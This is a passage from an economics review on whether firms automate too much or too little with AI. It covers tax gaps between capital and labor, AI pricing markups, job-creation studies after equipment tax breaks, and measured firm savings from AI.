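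Users of new products can gain far more than the sellers do. The economist Avinash Collis estimates that Americans got about $97 billion of value from generative AI tools in 2024, beyond what they paid, while the companies selling the tools took in about $7 billion in the United States, so users kept about 93 percent of the gain. Society loses when companies don't launch a product because its revenue wouldn't cover its cost, even though its value to users would. The 93 percent share doesn't by itself measure that loss, because companies did launch these products.

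New jobs can also bring gains that employers ignore. If a startup hires someone for $30 an hour whose next best option is worth $24, she gains $6 an hour that the founder does not count. Here the labor wedge is a reason to deploy more AI. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compares industries before and after the release of ChatGPT, ranking them by how many of their tasks people bring to Anthropic's Claude. Startup formation rose 20 percent more in the highly exposed industries than in the others. The startups were smaller than usual, but employment in new firms rose by 7 percent and average earnings there by 5 percent. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar increase in startups in Chinese areas that already had more AI skills, all of it in small firms.

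These jobs are a small part of the economy so far. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) finds no sign in US data through early 2026 that newly opened workplaces add more jobs in industries exposed to AI than in others. If displaced workers did end up in better-paid jobs, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model would also imply that firms automate too little.

### What holds adoption back

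Esposito and Zhang report that 24 percent of US businesses with employees used AI in October 2026, although 45 percent of employed adults were using generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter. Part of the gap arises because a large firm employs many people but counts as only one business. Earlier technologies also spread slowly. Eight years after the first big transmission line from Niagara Falls, electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power, partly because factories had to change their layouts to use them well.

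Slow deployment can be socially optimal. If an AI system costs $25 an hour plus $5 an hour for checking and maintenance, a firm that instead keeps a worker who costs $30 an hour has made no mistake. Integration costs lead to too little adoption only when they exceed the firm's own gain but not the total gain to society.

Inertia is different, because a firm that sticks to old routines may also be giving up its own profit. *From Exposure to Adoption*, a 2026 study of European workplaces, offers some indirect evidence of inertia. It finds no detectable effect of early AI use on whether workers report losing or gaining tasks, possibly because employers are fitting AI into existing jobs instead of reorganizing the work.

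Regulation can block the most valuable uses of AI along with the marginal ones. Suppose an AI system could do the $30 worker's task for $10, but a licensing rule reserves the task for people. The rule costs society $14 an hour after subtracting the $6 the worker would lose, whereas society loses $4 an hour when a firm replaces her with a $28 system. The rule may be worth that cost if it prevents accidents, but not if it only protects the income of license holders.

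The last brake is the price of AI, which sellers with few competitors can set well above what their systems cost to run.

### How a socially minded company would price AI

In *The Price of Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask what an AI company should charge if it cares about more than profit. Pascual Restrepo also co-wrote the studies of taxes and lost rents that find too much automation, and he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

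Their starting point is a standard rule for a company with no competitors, in which P is the price, C is the cost of supplying one more unit and ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price:

(P − C)/P = M/ε

A company that wants only profit sets M at 1. If it also cares about the total gain to society, it sets M lower, because a lower price lets more people use the AI. If it cares about inequality, it raises M when the AI competes with poorer workers and lowers it when the AI competes with richer ones. If it cares about labor market stability, it raises M, because it counts each percentage point drop in workers' pay as a loss.

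Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 detailed US occupations. For each one, they assume that a single company develops an AI system that does the job as well as people do, at half the cost. Pay in the occupation then falls to the price of the AI, and workers leave at 4 percent a year. They use the weights for rich and poor households implied by the US tax system. The table shows the markup, which is how far the AI's price exceeds the cost of running it.

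| What the seller cares about | Markup at first | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and welfare | About 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stability | Above 32%, most for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| Profit, welfare and stability | 33% for the lowest-paid jobs, 15% for the highest | 20% |
| Welfare and stability only (a government) | 7% for the lowest-paid jobs, under 1% for the highest | 0% |

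In every occupation, the gain from wider use exceeds the loss from greater income inequality, so a company that cares about welfare should charge less than half the usual markup. Suppose people work 1 million hours a year in the $30 job, and AI can do it for $15 an hour. A company seeking only profit would charge nearly $20. On the model's assumptions, cutting the price to $15 would cost the company about $11.9 million and workers $4.7 million, but buyers would gain about $25.2 million, so society would gain $8.6 million overall.

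Inequality barely affects this calculation because low-paid workers often live in households that are not poor. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income. By Lehr and Restrepo's weights, an extra dollar paid to people in the lowest-paid jobs is therefore worth only about a cent more than a dollar spread evenly. Even with weights ten times as strong, the markup on AI that replaces these workers rises by only about one percentage point.

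A company that balances profit against stability initially charges more than the profit-maximizing price, especially for AI that replaces low-wage workers. As people move to other occupations, this reason to charge more disappears.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a tax on AI could do harm, because sellers with market power already restrict its use more than a government would want. That conclusion depends on there being one seller, which they assume rather than measure. In an extension with several competing sellers, the price is already close to cost, so stability and inequality become the main reasons to move it away from cost. Their model also leaves out the main reasons for thinking that firms automate too much. It assumes that pay adjusts until everyone who wants work has it, that no job pays more than the worker could earn elsewhere, and that an extra dollar is worth no more to a worker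 who is short of cash than to anyone else.

### Whether new work absorbs displaced workers

Advocates of faster deployment often answer fears about jobs with examples from history. David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested billions in AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*), argues that the economy lost about 1 million bookkeepers after the spreadsheet arrived but gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, points to cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers in each bank branch while banks opened more branches. He also cites a study of 17 countries in which robots raised wages and productivity without changing total hours worked. He thinks the United States has had too little automation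 outside manufacturing.

Better evidence comes from the index of job titles that the US Census Bureau updates as new kinds of work appear. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compare successive editions and estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They then match the text of patents to occupations and find that inventions that improve what an occupation produces lead to new job titles and more employment, while those that take over its tasks reduce employment and do not lead to new titles. We therefore cannot assume from this history that replacing people will itself create new work for them.

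The job-destroying effect of automation also seems to have grown stronger since 1980, while the job-creating effect of other inventions has not, although Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too rough to confirm this. New work used to appear largely in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but now appears mostly in high-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

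The 60 percent figure is probably too high. It rests on the assumption that if a tenth of an occupation's titles are new, a tenth of its workers hold them. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) instead counts workers directly, using workers' own descriptions of their jobs on census surveys. It finds that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles added since 1970, whereas the older method gives about one in three. New work pays slightly more than comparable existing work, but it goes disproportionately to people who are under 30 and well educated, so a displaced clerk in her fifties is among the least likely to get it.

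New jobs also tend to arrive after the old ones disappear. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new US employers added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year while existing firms lost almost 1 million. In Esposito and Zhang's model of AI, a sudden 50 percent gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent, and hours take about three years to recover. If the same gain arrives over seven years, hours never fall by more than a quarter of a percent. These results support both the optimists' view that work returns and Beraja and Zorzi's view that a slower transition does less damage.

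### The price of waiting

The value people place on chatbots is one measure of what delay costs. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, used experiments to measure how much US adults would have to be paid to go without AI chatbots for a month. The average in March 2026 was $124.50, or about $172 billion a year for 115 million users, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

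At that rate, withdrawing chatbots for 90 days would cost users about $42 billion. To be worth it, the pause would have to lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. Delaying a new model would cost users much less, because they would still have the old one. The average user's valuation rose by $26.50 a month between the two surveys. If better models caused the whole rise, a 90-day delay would cost users about $9 billion, and lowering the chance of the same disaster by 0.09 percentage points would justify it.

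These figures could be too high or too low. The median user wanted only $11.40, so the average depends heavily on a minority who value chatbots very highly. In a July 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that individual valuations had fallen slightly since March. But the figures leave out what businesses gain. They are also weak evidence about tasks where firms choose between AI and a worker, since most chatbot users are not replacing an employee.

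### Both effects at the marginal task

Someone can accept all these benefits and still think firms automate too much. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, find both gains and losses. After ChatGPT's release, startups whose work was more exposed to AI cut staff within two quarters, mostly in junior and implementation roles. Their former employees spent longer unemployed and moved to lower-paying jobs. But the startups became more productive and grew faster, and hiring by new firms offset the job losses, so total employment did not change.

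The dispute is about the marginal task, where the firm has almost no saving to pass on to customers but the $30 worker still loses $6. A benefit that the firm's comparison doesn't count, such as the AI seller's markup or knowledge that others copy, can outweigh her loss. The markup matters because an AI system priced at $30 uses less than $30 of resources. The table leaves out the other benefits and harms to outsiders.

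| Markup in the price of AI | Resources a $30 system uses | Society's gain when it replaces the $30 worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30.00 | −$6.00 |
| 15% | $26.09 | −$2.09 |
| 25% | $24.00 | $0 |
| 32% | $22.73 | +$1.27 |
| 50% | $20.00 | +$4.00 |

With a $6 wedge, firms automate too little if the markup is above 25 percent and too much if it is below. But the markup applies only to what the firm buys from the seller. If half of the $30 goes to integration and checking, a 32 percent markup gives the seller a gain of only $3.64 an hour, and replacing her still costs society $2.36. Lehr and Restrepo's argument is therefore strongest for AI that needs little supervision and comes from a seller with few rivals.

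## Whether the tax gap is real and costs jobs

The argument that taxes cause over-automation starts from Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate that taxes take a quarter or more of what US employers spend on labor but only about a twentieth of the return on software and equipment. This gap does harm only if it still appears when the tax code is examined more closely, and if cheaper capital leads firms to replace workers instead of hiring more. Critics have challenged the estimate, while other economists have looked for the effect on jobs in data from factories, counties and small businesses.

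### Equal treatment on the firm's tax return

Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, and Watson, of the Tax Foundation, both point out that firms already deduct wages in the year they pay them. Michel therefore calls expensing equal treatment, not a subsidy. He is right about the corporate tax. A corporation gets back 21 percent of its spending whether it spends on workers or capital, then pays 21 percent tax on whatever the spending brings in.

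The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP 2026), which favors stronger taxes on large corporations, argues that deducting machines at once favors them over workers. A company can generally deduct a $500,000 machine immediately, but if it pays a worker $500,000 over ten years, it deducts the wages over ten years. However, it also pays the wages over ten years, so in both cases it takes the deduction when it pays and saves 21 percent of the payment in tax. This difference in timing favors the machine only if the company borrows to buy it, because the company then takes the whole deduction at the start, repays the lender later and deducts the interest too. The Congressional Research Service puts the tax rate on a corporation's new software at minus 23.3 percent if the corporation borrows the full price, and at 7.8 percent if shareholders provide the money.

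The main tax difference between workers and machines lies outside the corporate tax, which can treat the two alike. Wages are still subject to payroll and income taxes, whereas expensing cancels the corporate tax on a typical new machine and leaves only light taxes on the investors. With a typical mix of financing, investors keep about $98 of each $100 that new software has to earn. By Acemoglu and colleagues' measure, a worker keeps the equivalent of $74.50 of each $100 her employer spends on her.

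This light treatment covers equipment and software, not all capital. Michel notes that firms must still deduct the cost of most buildings other than factories over three to four decades, and the Congressional Research Service puts the rate on commercial buildings at 22.1 percent. Training may be one area where machines get better treatment even on the firm's own tax return. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University complains that a business can expense an AI server immediately but faces restrictions on deducting the cost of retraining the people who will use it.

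### Which tax rate matters for automation

Michel concludes that capital and labor bear roughly similar taxes. He cites a US Treasury estimate that federal taxes take 17 percent of labor income on average, and estimates by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that taxes generally take roughly 25 to 35 percent of the return on investment. Watson cites Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that taxes on labor were only slightly higher than taxes on capital in 2018.

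These are average rates, which cover both highly profitable investments and barely profitable ones. The Congressional Research Service estimates marginal rates, which apply to an investment that is barely worth making. Expensing widens the gap between the two. Suppose a $100 machine will bring in $106 a year from now, and investors could earn 6 percent elsewhere. Deducting the cost saves the firm $21 in tax today. It pays $22.26 in tax next year, which is worth $21 today, so in effect it pays no corporate tax. If the machine brings in $130, next year's tax is $27.30, worth $25.75 today, and the firm pays $4.75 on balance. In effect, the government taxes only the return above what investors need to make the investment worthwhile.

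A very profitable company can therefore pay a high average rate and still face almost no tax on its least profitable investments. Watson thinks a tax on capital should work that way. The marginal rate is the relevant one here because the dispute is about tasks on which AI is barely profitable. Even if labor is taxed at only 17 percent, as Michel says, that is about five times the marginal rate of 3.3 percent on a corporation's equipment.

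Michel's other objection to the 5 percent figure concerns timing. Eric Zwick, a University of Chicago economist who commented on Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, raised the same concern. Their estimate draws on the tax that companies actually paid each year. Bonus depreciation lowers those payments at first and raises them later, when firms have fewer deductions left, so a year of low payments can make the tax look lighter than it is. The Congressional Research Service avoids this problem by converting all the taxes over an asset's life into today's money, and its marginal rates are still low. Zwick's concern therefore counts more against the size of the fall that Acemoglu and colleagues report between 2000 and the 2010s than against the low rate today. (He also suspects that tax rules in the early 1980s were kinder to capital than the recent ones.)

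Zwick doubts that rules on when firms deduct assets can have much effect on automation. If a corporation would otherwise deduct a $100 asset in five equal yearly parts, starting now, deducting it all at once is worth 81 cents at an interest rate of 2 percent and $2.57 at 7 percent. A tax break of that size could explain much automation only if firms switched very readily between people and machines.

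Finally, Michel argues that the payroll tax may not make workers more expensive because, he writes, economists generally expect it to come out of workers' pay. He accepts that the tax still affects how people behave. If workers do bear the tax, abolishing it would raise take-home pay, but a job that costs the employer $30 an hour would still cost $30, and the firm would automate the same tasks. That weakens the case for slowing automation by cutting payroll taxes. But if AI replaces a worker and she stops working, the treasury still loses the tax on her wages, whoever bore it, and the firm does not count that loss.

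### Whether the gap is too wide

Taxing capital less than labor can be good policy if taxes discourage saving more than they discourage work. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises by 0.65 percent when its owners keep 1 percent more of the return, close to their figure of 0.7 for labor. Zwick points out that a well-known study of the first round of bonus depreciation puts the capital figure between 6 and 14. Katz thinks that the capital figure could exceed 1, because capital moves easily between countries, and that the labor figure could be lower than Acemoglu and colleagues allow.

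If 25.5 percent is the right tax on labor, Acemoglu and colleagues' formulas imply a corresponding tax rate on capital. The table shows how this rate changes with the supply response of capital, keeping their other assumptions.

| Rise in capital supply when owners keep 1% more | Best tax on capital |
|---|---|
| 0.65% | 32% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 6% | 5% |
| 14% | 2% |

If the response is 6, the best tax rate on capital is about what the United States charges on software and equipment, so the tax code would not be biased against labor. It would still be clearly biased if the response is 1.

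The economist Robert Hall called a value below 1 extremely low, because wealthy people supply most capital and the saving habits of a typical household reveal little about them. Acemoglu replied that individual firms may get capital easily, but that the supply from the economy's savers as a whole is less flexible. He thinks the best studies put the response near 0.7, though he called the evidence noisy. His co-author Restrepo said the gains in employment and welfare held up when they tried higher values. But Zwick noted that the wealth-tax studies behind the 0.65 figure cover small groups. More recently, Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant (2026), in *Inelastic Capital*, argue that a rise in desired saving raises the price of capital as well as its quantity. Their argument counts against an unlimited response but does not support any particular number.

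Zwick also objects that Acemoglu and colleagues allow for frictions in the labor market but not in the capital market, where lenders may refuse to finance good projects because they know too little about them. This omission matters less than the supply response. If capital had a friction as large as labor's and it entered the formula in the same way, the 32 percent in the table's first row would fall only to about 27 percent. James Poterba, an economist at MIT, suggested that low taxes on equipment and software might also make up for benefits that investors cannot capture, such as the faster spread of new technology.

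Zwick concluded that reasonable changes to the assumptions would alter the paper's numbers, but that its qualitative results are "on firmer ground". The table suggests this holds only if the supply of capital responds moderately, because the bias disappears at the top of the range he cited. The evidence for a gap between the two tax rates is strong, and Gordon and Patel also treat lighter taxes on capital as a fact in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a commentary for the nonpartisan Tax Policy Center. The evidence that the gap is too wide is much weaker.

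### AI that firms rent

Many firms rent AI by subscription or per request. They deduct these fees as they deduct wages, so expensing helps the owners of data centers first. Amazon, one of the largest, says faster deductions help it in the short term but do not change the total tax it pays, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout*. Amazon benefits because it can use the money until the tax comes due.

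Little of that benefit can reach users. If equipment makes up half the cost of an AI service, and the seller passes on the 2025 law's full 2.5 percent saving on equipment, the price of a $28 system falls by 35 cents. That would change a firm's choice between AI and a worker only on tasks where the two already cost nearly the same.

Payroll tax can matter more than expensing for a firm that rents AI. Faivre and Cen point out that an employer reduces its payroll tax bill when it replaces staff with AI. On a job that costs the employer $30 an hour in salary and payroll tax, its half of the tax is about $2.13 an hour, six times the possible saving from expensing. (If Michel is right about who bears the tax, the salary would be about $2.13 higher without it, and the employer's choice would be the same.) Most of the tax advantage of rented AI therefore comes from taxes on work, and a law that ended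 expensing for data centers would remove little of it.

Firms that run AI on their own servers, by contrast, get the deduction themselves, as did the factories and small businesses in economists' studies of responses to past tax breaks.

### What happened to jobs when machines got cheaper

Cheaper equipment can lead a firm to automate more tasks and employ fewer people, but it can also lower the firm's costs so that it sells more and needs more people. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) measures the overall effect in US manufacturing. Bonus depreciation lets firms take tax deductions sooner, so it helps a plant more if it would otherwise have to spread its deductions over many years. The paper uses confidential Census Bureau records from 1997 to 2011 to compare the third of plants that gained most with the rest, before and after the policy began.

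The favored plants raised their investment by 15.8 percent relative to the others. By 2011 they had 7.8 percent more capital and 9.5 percent more employees. The two groups had been on similar paths before the tax break, and investment rose far more in assets that qualified for it than in assets that did not. Both findings suggest that the tax break, not some other change in manufacturing, caused the difference. The effect on employment was larger in industries that were more likely to adopt robots.

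Lower costs led the favored plants to use about 10 percent more of every input, and Curtis and colleagues attribute 90 percent of the rise in production jobs to this expansion. But output per unit of input did not rise, and average pay fell by 2.7 percent. The plants hired more young, less educated, female, Black and Hispanic workers, and this change in the workforce accounts for the whole fall in pay.

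Comparisons of this kind can overstate the number of new jobs because, when a favored plant wins orders from a rival, the rival's losses widen the measured gap. In an industry with two groups of equal size, if one group gained 4.75 percent and the other lost 4.75 percent, the gap would be about 9.5 percent with no new jobs overall. Curtis and colleagues check for shifts of business between plants and industries and still find that firms did not readily replace workers with machines, but this does not establish how many jobs the country gained.

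*Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2019) applied a similar method to US counties and included service industries. In Hunterdon County, New Jersey, 16 percent of employees worked in the industries that gained most from bonus depreciation, compared with 56 percent in nearby Atlantic County. Being at the 75th percentile on this measure rather than the 25th raised a county's employment by an average of 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2012. Pay per worker did not rise.

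Garrett and colleagues calculate from this gap that the policy created 6.24 million jobs at a cost of $20,000 to $50,000 each, far less than the $160,000 or more per job in Acemoglu and colleagues' simulation of capital tax cuts. But 6.24 million jobs would be 5.7 percent of US employment in 2001, which is a lot for a policy that made new investment only about 2.25 percent cheaper. Some of the gain probably came from people and business moving between counties. Garrett and colleagues warn that their method cannot show whether national employment rose or fell.

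Their results also depend on the period. The favored counties gained jobs until 2005 but not after, although earlier research found that bonus depreciation raised investment even more from 2008 to 2012. Industries prone to automation gained the most jobs at first, then lost them fastest after 2006. In a draft from February 2019, Garrett and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that firms could replace workers with machines more easily than before, and urged policymakers to be extremely cautious. Three months later, after their estimate of the effect on employment had changed from 1.9 to 2.1 percent, they concluded that the worst fears were overblown. In the later version, they suggest that firms first replaced old equipment, which needed operators, and turned to more machine-intensive methods once they expected the tax break to last. If that is right, the permanent expensing in the 2025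 law could do less for jobs than the temporary version did in its early years.

### Which workers gained and which lost

Steady total employment can hide large losses for particular workers. Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, examined Section 179, a separate rule that lets small businesses expense equipment and software up to a limit. Congress raised the limit from $24,000 in 2002 to $500,000 in 2010, but only some states raised it for their own taxes. They compared small firms in those states with similar firms elsewhere. To separate the rule's effect from other changes in the same state, they also looked at companies too large to qualify.

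In the 2018 draft of the study, Tuzel and Zhang estimate that a $250,000 increase in a state's limit led eligible firms to own 1.7 percent more computers. The firms hired skilled staff immediately but cut routine jobs, such as bank teller and tax preparer, over the following years. Total employment barely changed. The table compares these results with those for manufacturing plants. The tax breaks differ in size, so the direction of each change is more informative than its magnitude.

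| Study | Type of worker | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Curtis and colleagues | Production workers in factories | +11.5% |
| Curtis and colleagues | Other factory staff | +8.1% |
| Tuzel and Zhang | Skilled workers | +3.5% |
| Tuzel and Zhang | Routine workers | −6% |
| Tuzel and Zhang | Other less skilled workers, such as janitors and drivers | No clear change |

The two studies differ most on people who do repetitive work, most likely because they looked at different kinds of equipment. A new machine tool needs someone to run it, while a computer can do much of a clerk's job by itself. The delay in job losses also matters, because a study that stopped a year after the tax break would have found the new skilled jobs but missed most of the lost routine ones. In *The Effect of Tax Incentives on U.S. Manufacturing*, Ohrn (2017) also found a delay, but factory employment did not respond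 until several years after states adopted the tax breaks.

None of these studies finds that tax breaks for equipment reduced total employment at the firms or in the places that received them. That counts against the simplest version of the tax argument, in which cheaper capital means fewer jobs. But when a bank displaces a teller and hires an analyst, the new job does not help the teller, and Tuzel and Zhang did not track where individual workers went.

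### From machines to AI

Computers are a better guide to AI than factory equipment is, but an imperfect one. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) argue that a technology's effect on a job depends on how many of the job's tasks it takes over. Automatic telephone exchanges did most of what operators did, and demand for operators collapsed. A tool that only files an academic's expense reports frees her time for other work, and might even raise demand for academics. If AI does most of a customer support agent's tasks, demand for agents is likely to fall as it did for operators.

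To grow, a firm that cuts its costs also needs customers who will buy more. Katz cites research on France in which automation raised employment in industries that faced foreign competition but not in others. A factory that lowers its prices can win orders from abroad, but a bank that halves the cost of answering support calls will not receive twice as many calls. The growth that created most of the new jobs in the plants Curtis and colleagues studied may therefore be weaker in the services where firms are adopting AI.

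Some of the jobs that AI creates will be at companies other than the ones that adopt it. Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (*Integrators*, 2026) linked Belgian firms' spending on machinery to the staff of their suppliers. They estimate that from 2003 to 2021, new machinery raised demand for highly educated technical workers by about 20 percentage points more than demand for less educated workers without technical training. All of that difference came from outside suppliers, such as companies that install robots. A study of the investing firm's own payroll would have missed it, and so would most studies of local labor markets, because many of the suppliers were in other areas. For AI, the equivalent suppliers are model developers and the consultants who fit AI into a client's work. A study of only the firms that use AI could therefore count the jobs lost there but miss many of the jobs created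 at suppliers.

Tuzel and Zhang also found that small businesses bought more equipment when the limit rose but did not lease more. A firm that rents AI is more like one that leases equipment than one that buys it, so past responses to these tax breaks may be weak evidence of how such firms will react to the 2025 law. The expected effect is modest even for capital that firms own. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) estimates that permanent expensing and two related provisions will increase the capital stock by 0.9 percent by 2035.

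Tax breaks for AI itself would be a more direct test. Between 2011 and 2020, many Chinese provinces offered cash subsidies or lower taxes to businesses that adopted AI, often without warning. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) uses the number of such policies in each province to help isolate the effect of AI on startups. It studies innovation, not employment, but the same policy differences between provinces could show whether subsidized startups hired fewer people, and for which kinds of work.

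## How much firms gain from replacing workers with AI

Society gains from replacing the $30 worker only if the firm saves more than the $6 she loses, which is 20 percent of her cost. With Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of rents, the threshold is 26 percent, not far below the 30 percent saving they take from studies of robots. Direct evidence on savings from AI is scarce because most experiments gave AI to workers instead of replacing them with it.

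### Experiments, accounts and surveys

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) summarize the best-known experiments. AI assistance raised customer support output by 15 percent and completed coding tasks by 26 percent, and people wrote 40 percent faster with it.

An employer can also use this kind of help to replace workers. If 100 support agents can each answer 15 percent more queries and the number of queries stays the same, 87 agents are enough. At $30 an hour per agent, the firm saves $390 an hour in wages. If the tool costs $1 an hour for each remaining agent, the firm's net gain is $303 an hour. The 13 agents who leave lose a total of $78 an hour, so society gains $225. A cheap tool that makes everyone slightly faster can therefore be much better for society than so-so automation, which replaces a whole job but costs nearly as much as the worker.

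The firm gets this saving only if it cuts hours. Fortune (2026) describes a study of 200 employees at a US technology company who saved time with AI but often spent it on other work. Most ended up working longer.

Rice and Guerrini, of the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, also looked for savings in company accounts. They used a language model to search 340,361 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, for signs that a company was actually using AI. They counted a company as an adopter after two calls in a row showed such signs, and compared 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that never adopted. The table shows how adopters' results changed after adoption relative to the non-adopters' results, in percentage points.

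| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in employment | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Yearly growth in sales | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Yearly growth in sales per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| Operating profit as a share of sales | −0.4 | +2.2 |

Only the fall in employment growth in the right-hand column is clearly more than chance. A profit margin 2.2 points higher would be a large gain, but adopters' margins were already drifting away from those of similar companies before they adopted, so AI may not be the cause. The job cuts are also too small to explain it. If payroll takes 30 percent of sales, a workforce 2 percent smaller after three years saves 0.6 percent of sales, before the firm pays for the AI. This measure of profit also leaves out depreciation, so a company that replaces staff with its own servers reports a higher margin even if the servers cost as much as the staff.

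*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a survey of 734 executives at US firms. They thought AI had made their firms more productive, mainly through new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. If replacing workers were already saving firms a great deal, cost cutting should have ranked higher. The gains executives perceived were larger than the measured ones, probably because the extra revenue takes time to arrive. They expected small net job cuts, with larger companies cutting more.

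Much of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. The experiments in customer support, writing and coding used models from 2024 or earlier. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that manufacturers lost productivity at first and gained later, but their data come from 2017 and 2021, before generative AI. The estimate in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* that 5.7 percent of work hours involved generative AI dates from mid-2025. Rice and Guerrini's accounts stop at the end of 2025. Since then, AI agents have become much better at working on their own, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes further progress between July and November 2026.

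Firms can probably replace more work today, and save more, than these studies could detect. The early losses that McElheran and colleagues found may persist even if their estimates become outdated, because they attribute the losses to the cost of reorganizing production, which better models do not remove.

### Why the cheapest choice often keeps people in the work

A firm's savings also depend on how much of a task it hands over to AI. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li and colleagues treat a task as a set of judgments that must reach a certain accuracy, such as whether a part is defective and in what way. An AI system becomes more accurate with more data, more computing power and a larger model, but each further gain in accuracy requires far larger increases than the last.

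A more accurate system leaves people with less uncertainty to resolve. Li and colleagues measure that uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory, because people take longer to decide when more answers are possible. An inspector choosing among eight equally likely defects needs three yes-or-no questions to find the right one. If the AI narrows the choice to two, she needs only one question, which saves about two-thirds of her deciding time.

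Suppose a firm buys 1,000 hours of inspection a year at $30 an hour, and the cost of AI rises with the share of the work it does. The last column counts the inspectors' time at $24 an hour, which is what it is worth to them.

| Share of work AI does | Cost of AI | Cost of remaining labor | Total for the firm | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| 50% | $3,000 | $15,000 | $18,000 | $15,000 |
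| 70% | $5,400 | $9,000 | $14,400 | $12,600 |
| 80% | $8,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 | $12,800 |
| 90% | $12,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 | $14,400 |
| 100% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The firm automates 80 percent of the work, slightly more than the 70 percent that is best for society. Going from 70 to 80 percent saves the firm $400 and costs society $200. Removing the last inspector would cost the firm more than using no AI.

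The overshoot disappears if ten firms split the cost of the AI equally. Automating 90 percent then costs each firm $4,200 and automating everything costs $5,000, so 90 percent is best for both the firm and society.

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks in 263 US occupations and asked 3,778 workers and experts how accurate the work has to be. For a firm that develops its own system, it is worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. When all firms share a system, the percentage rises sharply and the AI typically does most of the task.

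Most of the adopters that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed rent their AI, which puts them closer to the shared case. Li and colleagues also expect a considerably higher figure once their method covers language models. The 11 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much firms can profitably automate now. The reason for keeping workers is more reliable, since it depends on the last gains in accuracy costing more than the labor they save.

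Workers kept on to check the AI have to stay attentive, though. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that paying people enough to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI gets more reliable. An inspector who finds one error a month has little reason to keep looking. The firm may then pay for a safeguard that does not work, and customers bear part of the harm if missed errors reach them.

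### Misjudging the saving

Managers can also use more AI than is good for their own firm because they overestimate what it saves. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, timed experienced software developers working with and without it. People Managing People's *Can You Measure Judgment?* reports that the developers expected AI to make them about 24 percent faster, but it made them 19 percent slower. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

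METR now calls the slowdown historical, and in February 2026 it found some evidence that newer models speed developers up. Even so, developers may continue to misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a large behavioral study, found that AI can make a task feel shorter than it is because the work takes less effort.

Even a careful test can overstate the gain from AI if workers' skills fade as they use it. Suppose a worker handled 100 cases a month before AI arrived and handles 105 with it a year later, but could now handle only 90 without it. A test that takes the AI away for a month would show a gain of 15 cases, although the firm has gained only five. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas list mismeasured productivity among the ways a firm can end up automating too much, and cite a 2026 paper by Tommaso Bondi and Gentry Johnson,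 *Skill Atrophy and AI Productivity Measurement*.

A firm bears part of the loss from this mistake. Suppose a manager thinks an AI system costs $28 an hour, but it costs $33 once corrections are included. Replacing the $30 worker costs the firm $3 an hour and the worker $6, so society loses $9. The firm's incentive to find and fix the mistake comes only from its own $3 loss. Managers can also underestimate AI, and one who relied on METR's 2025 result today would probably use too little of it.

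### Skills that fade with use

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, explain why a firm might accept falling skills with full knowledge of what it is doing. In their model a worker's output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where u is the share of work she gives to AI and S is her skill. The number α is what AI contributes by itself, β is how far its contribution depends on her skill, and γ makes each further task less suited to AI. She learns by doing the work herself and forgets when AI does it, so her skill drifts toward her full potential multiplied by 1 − u.

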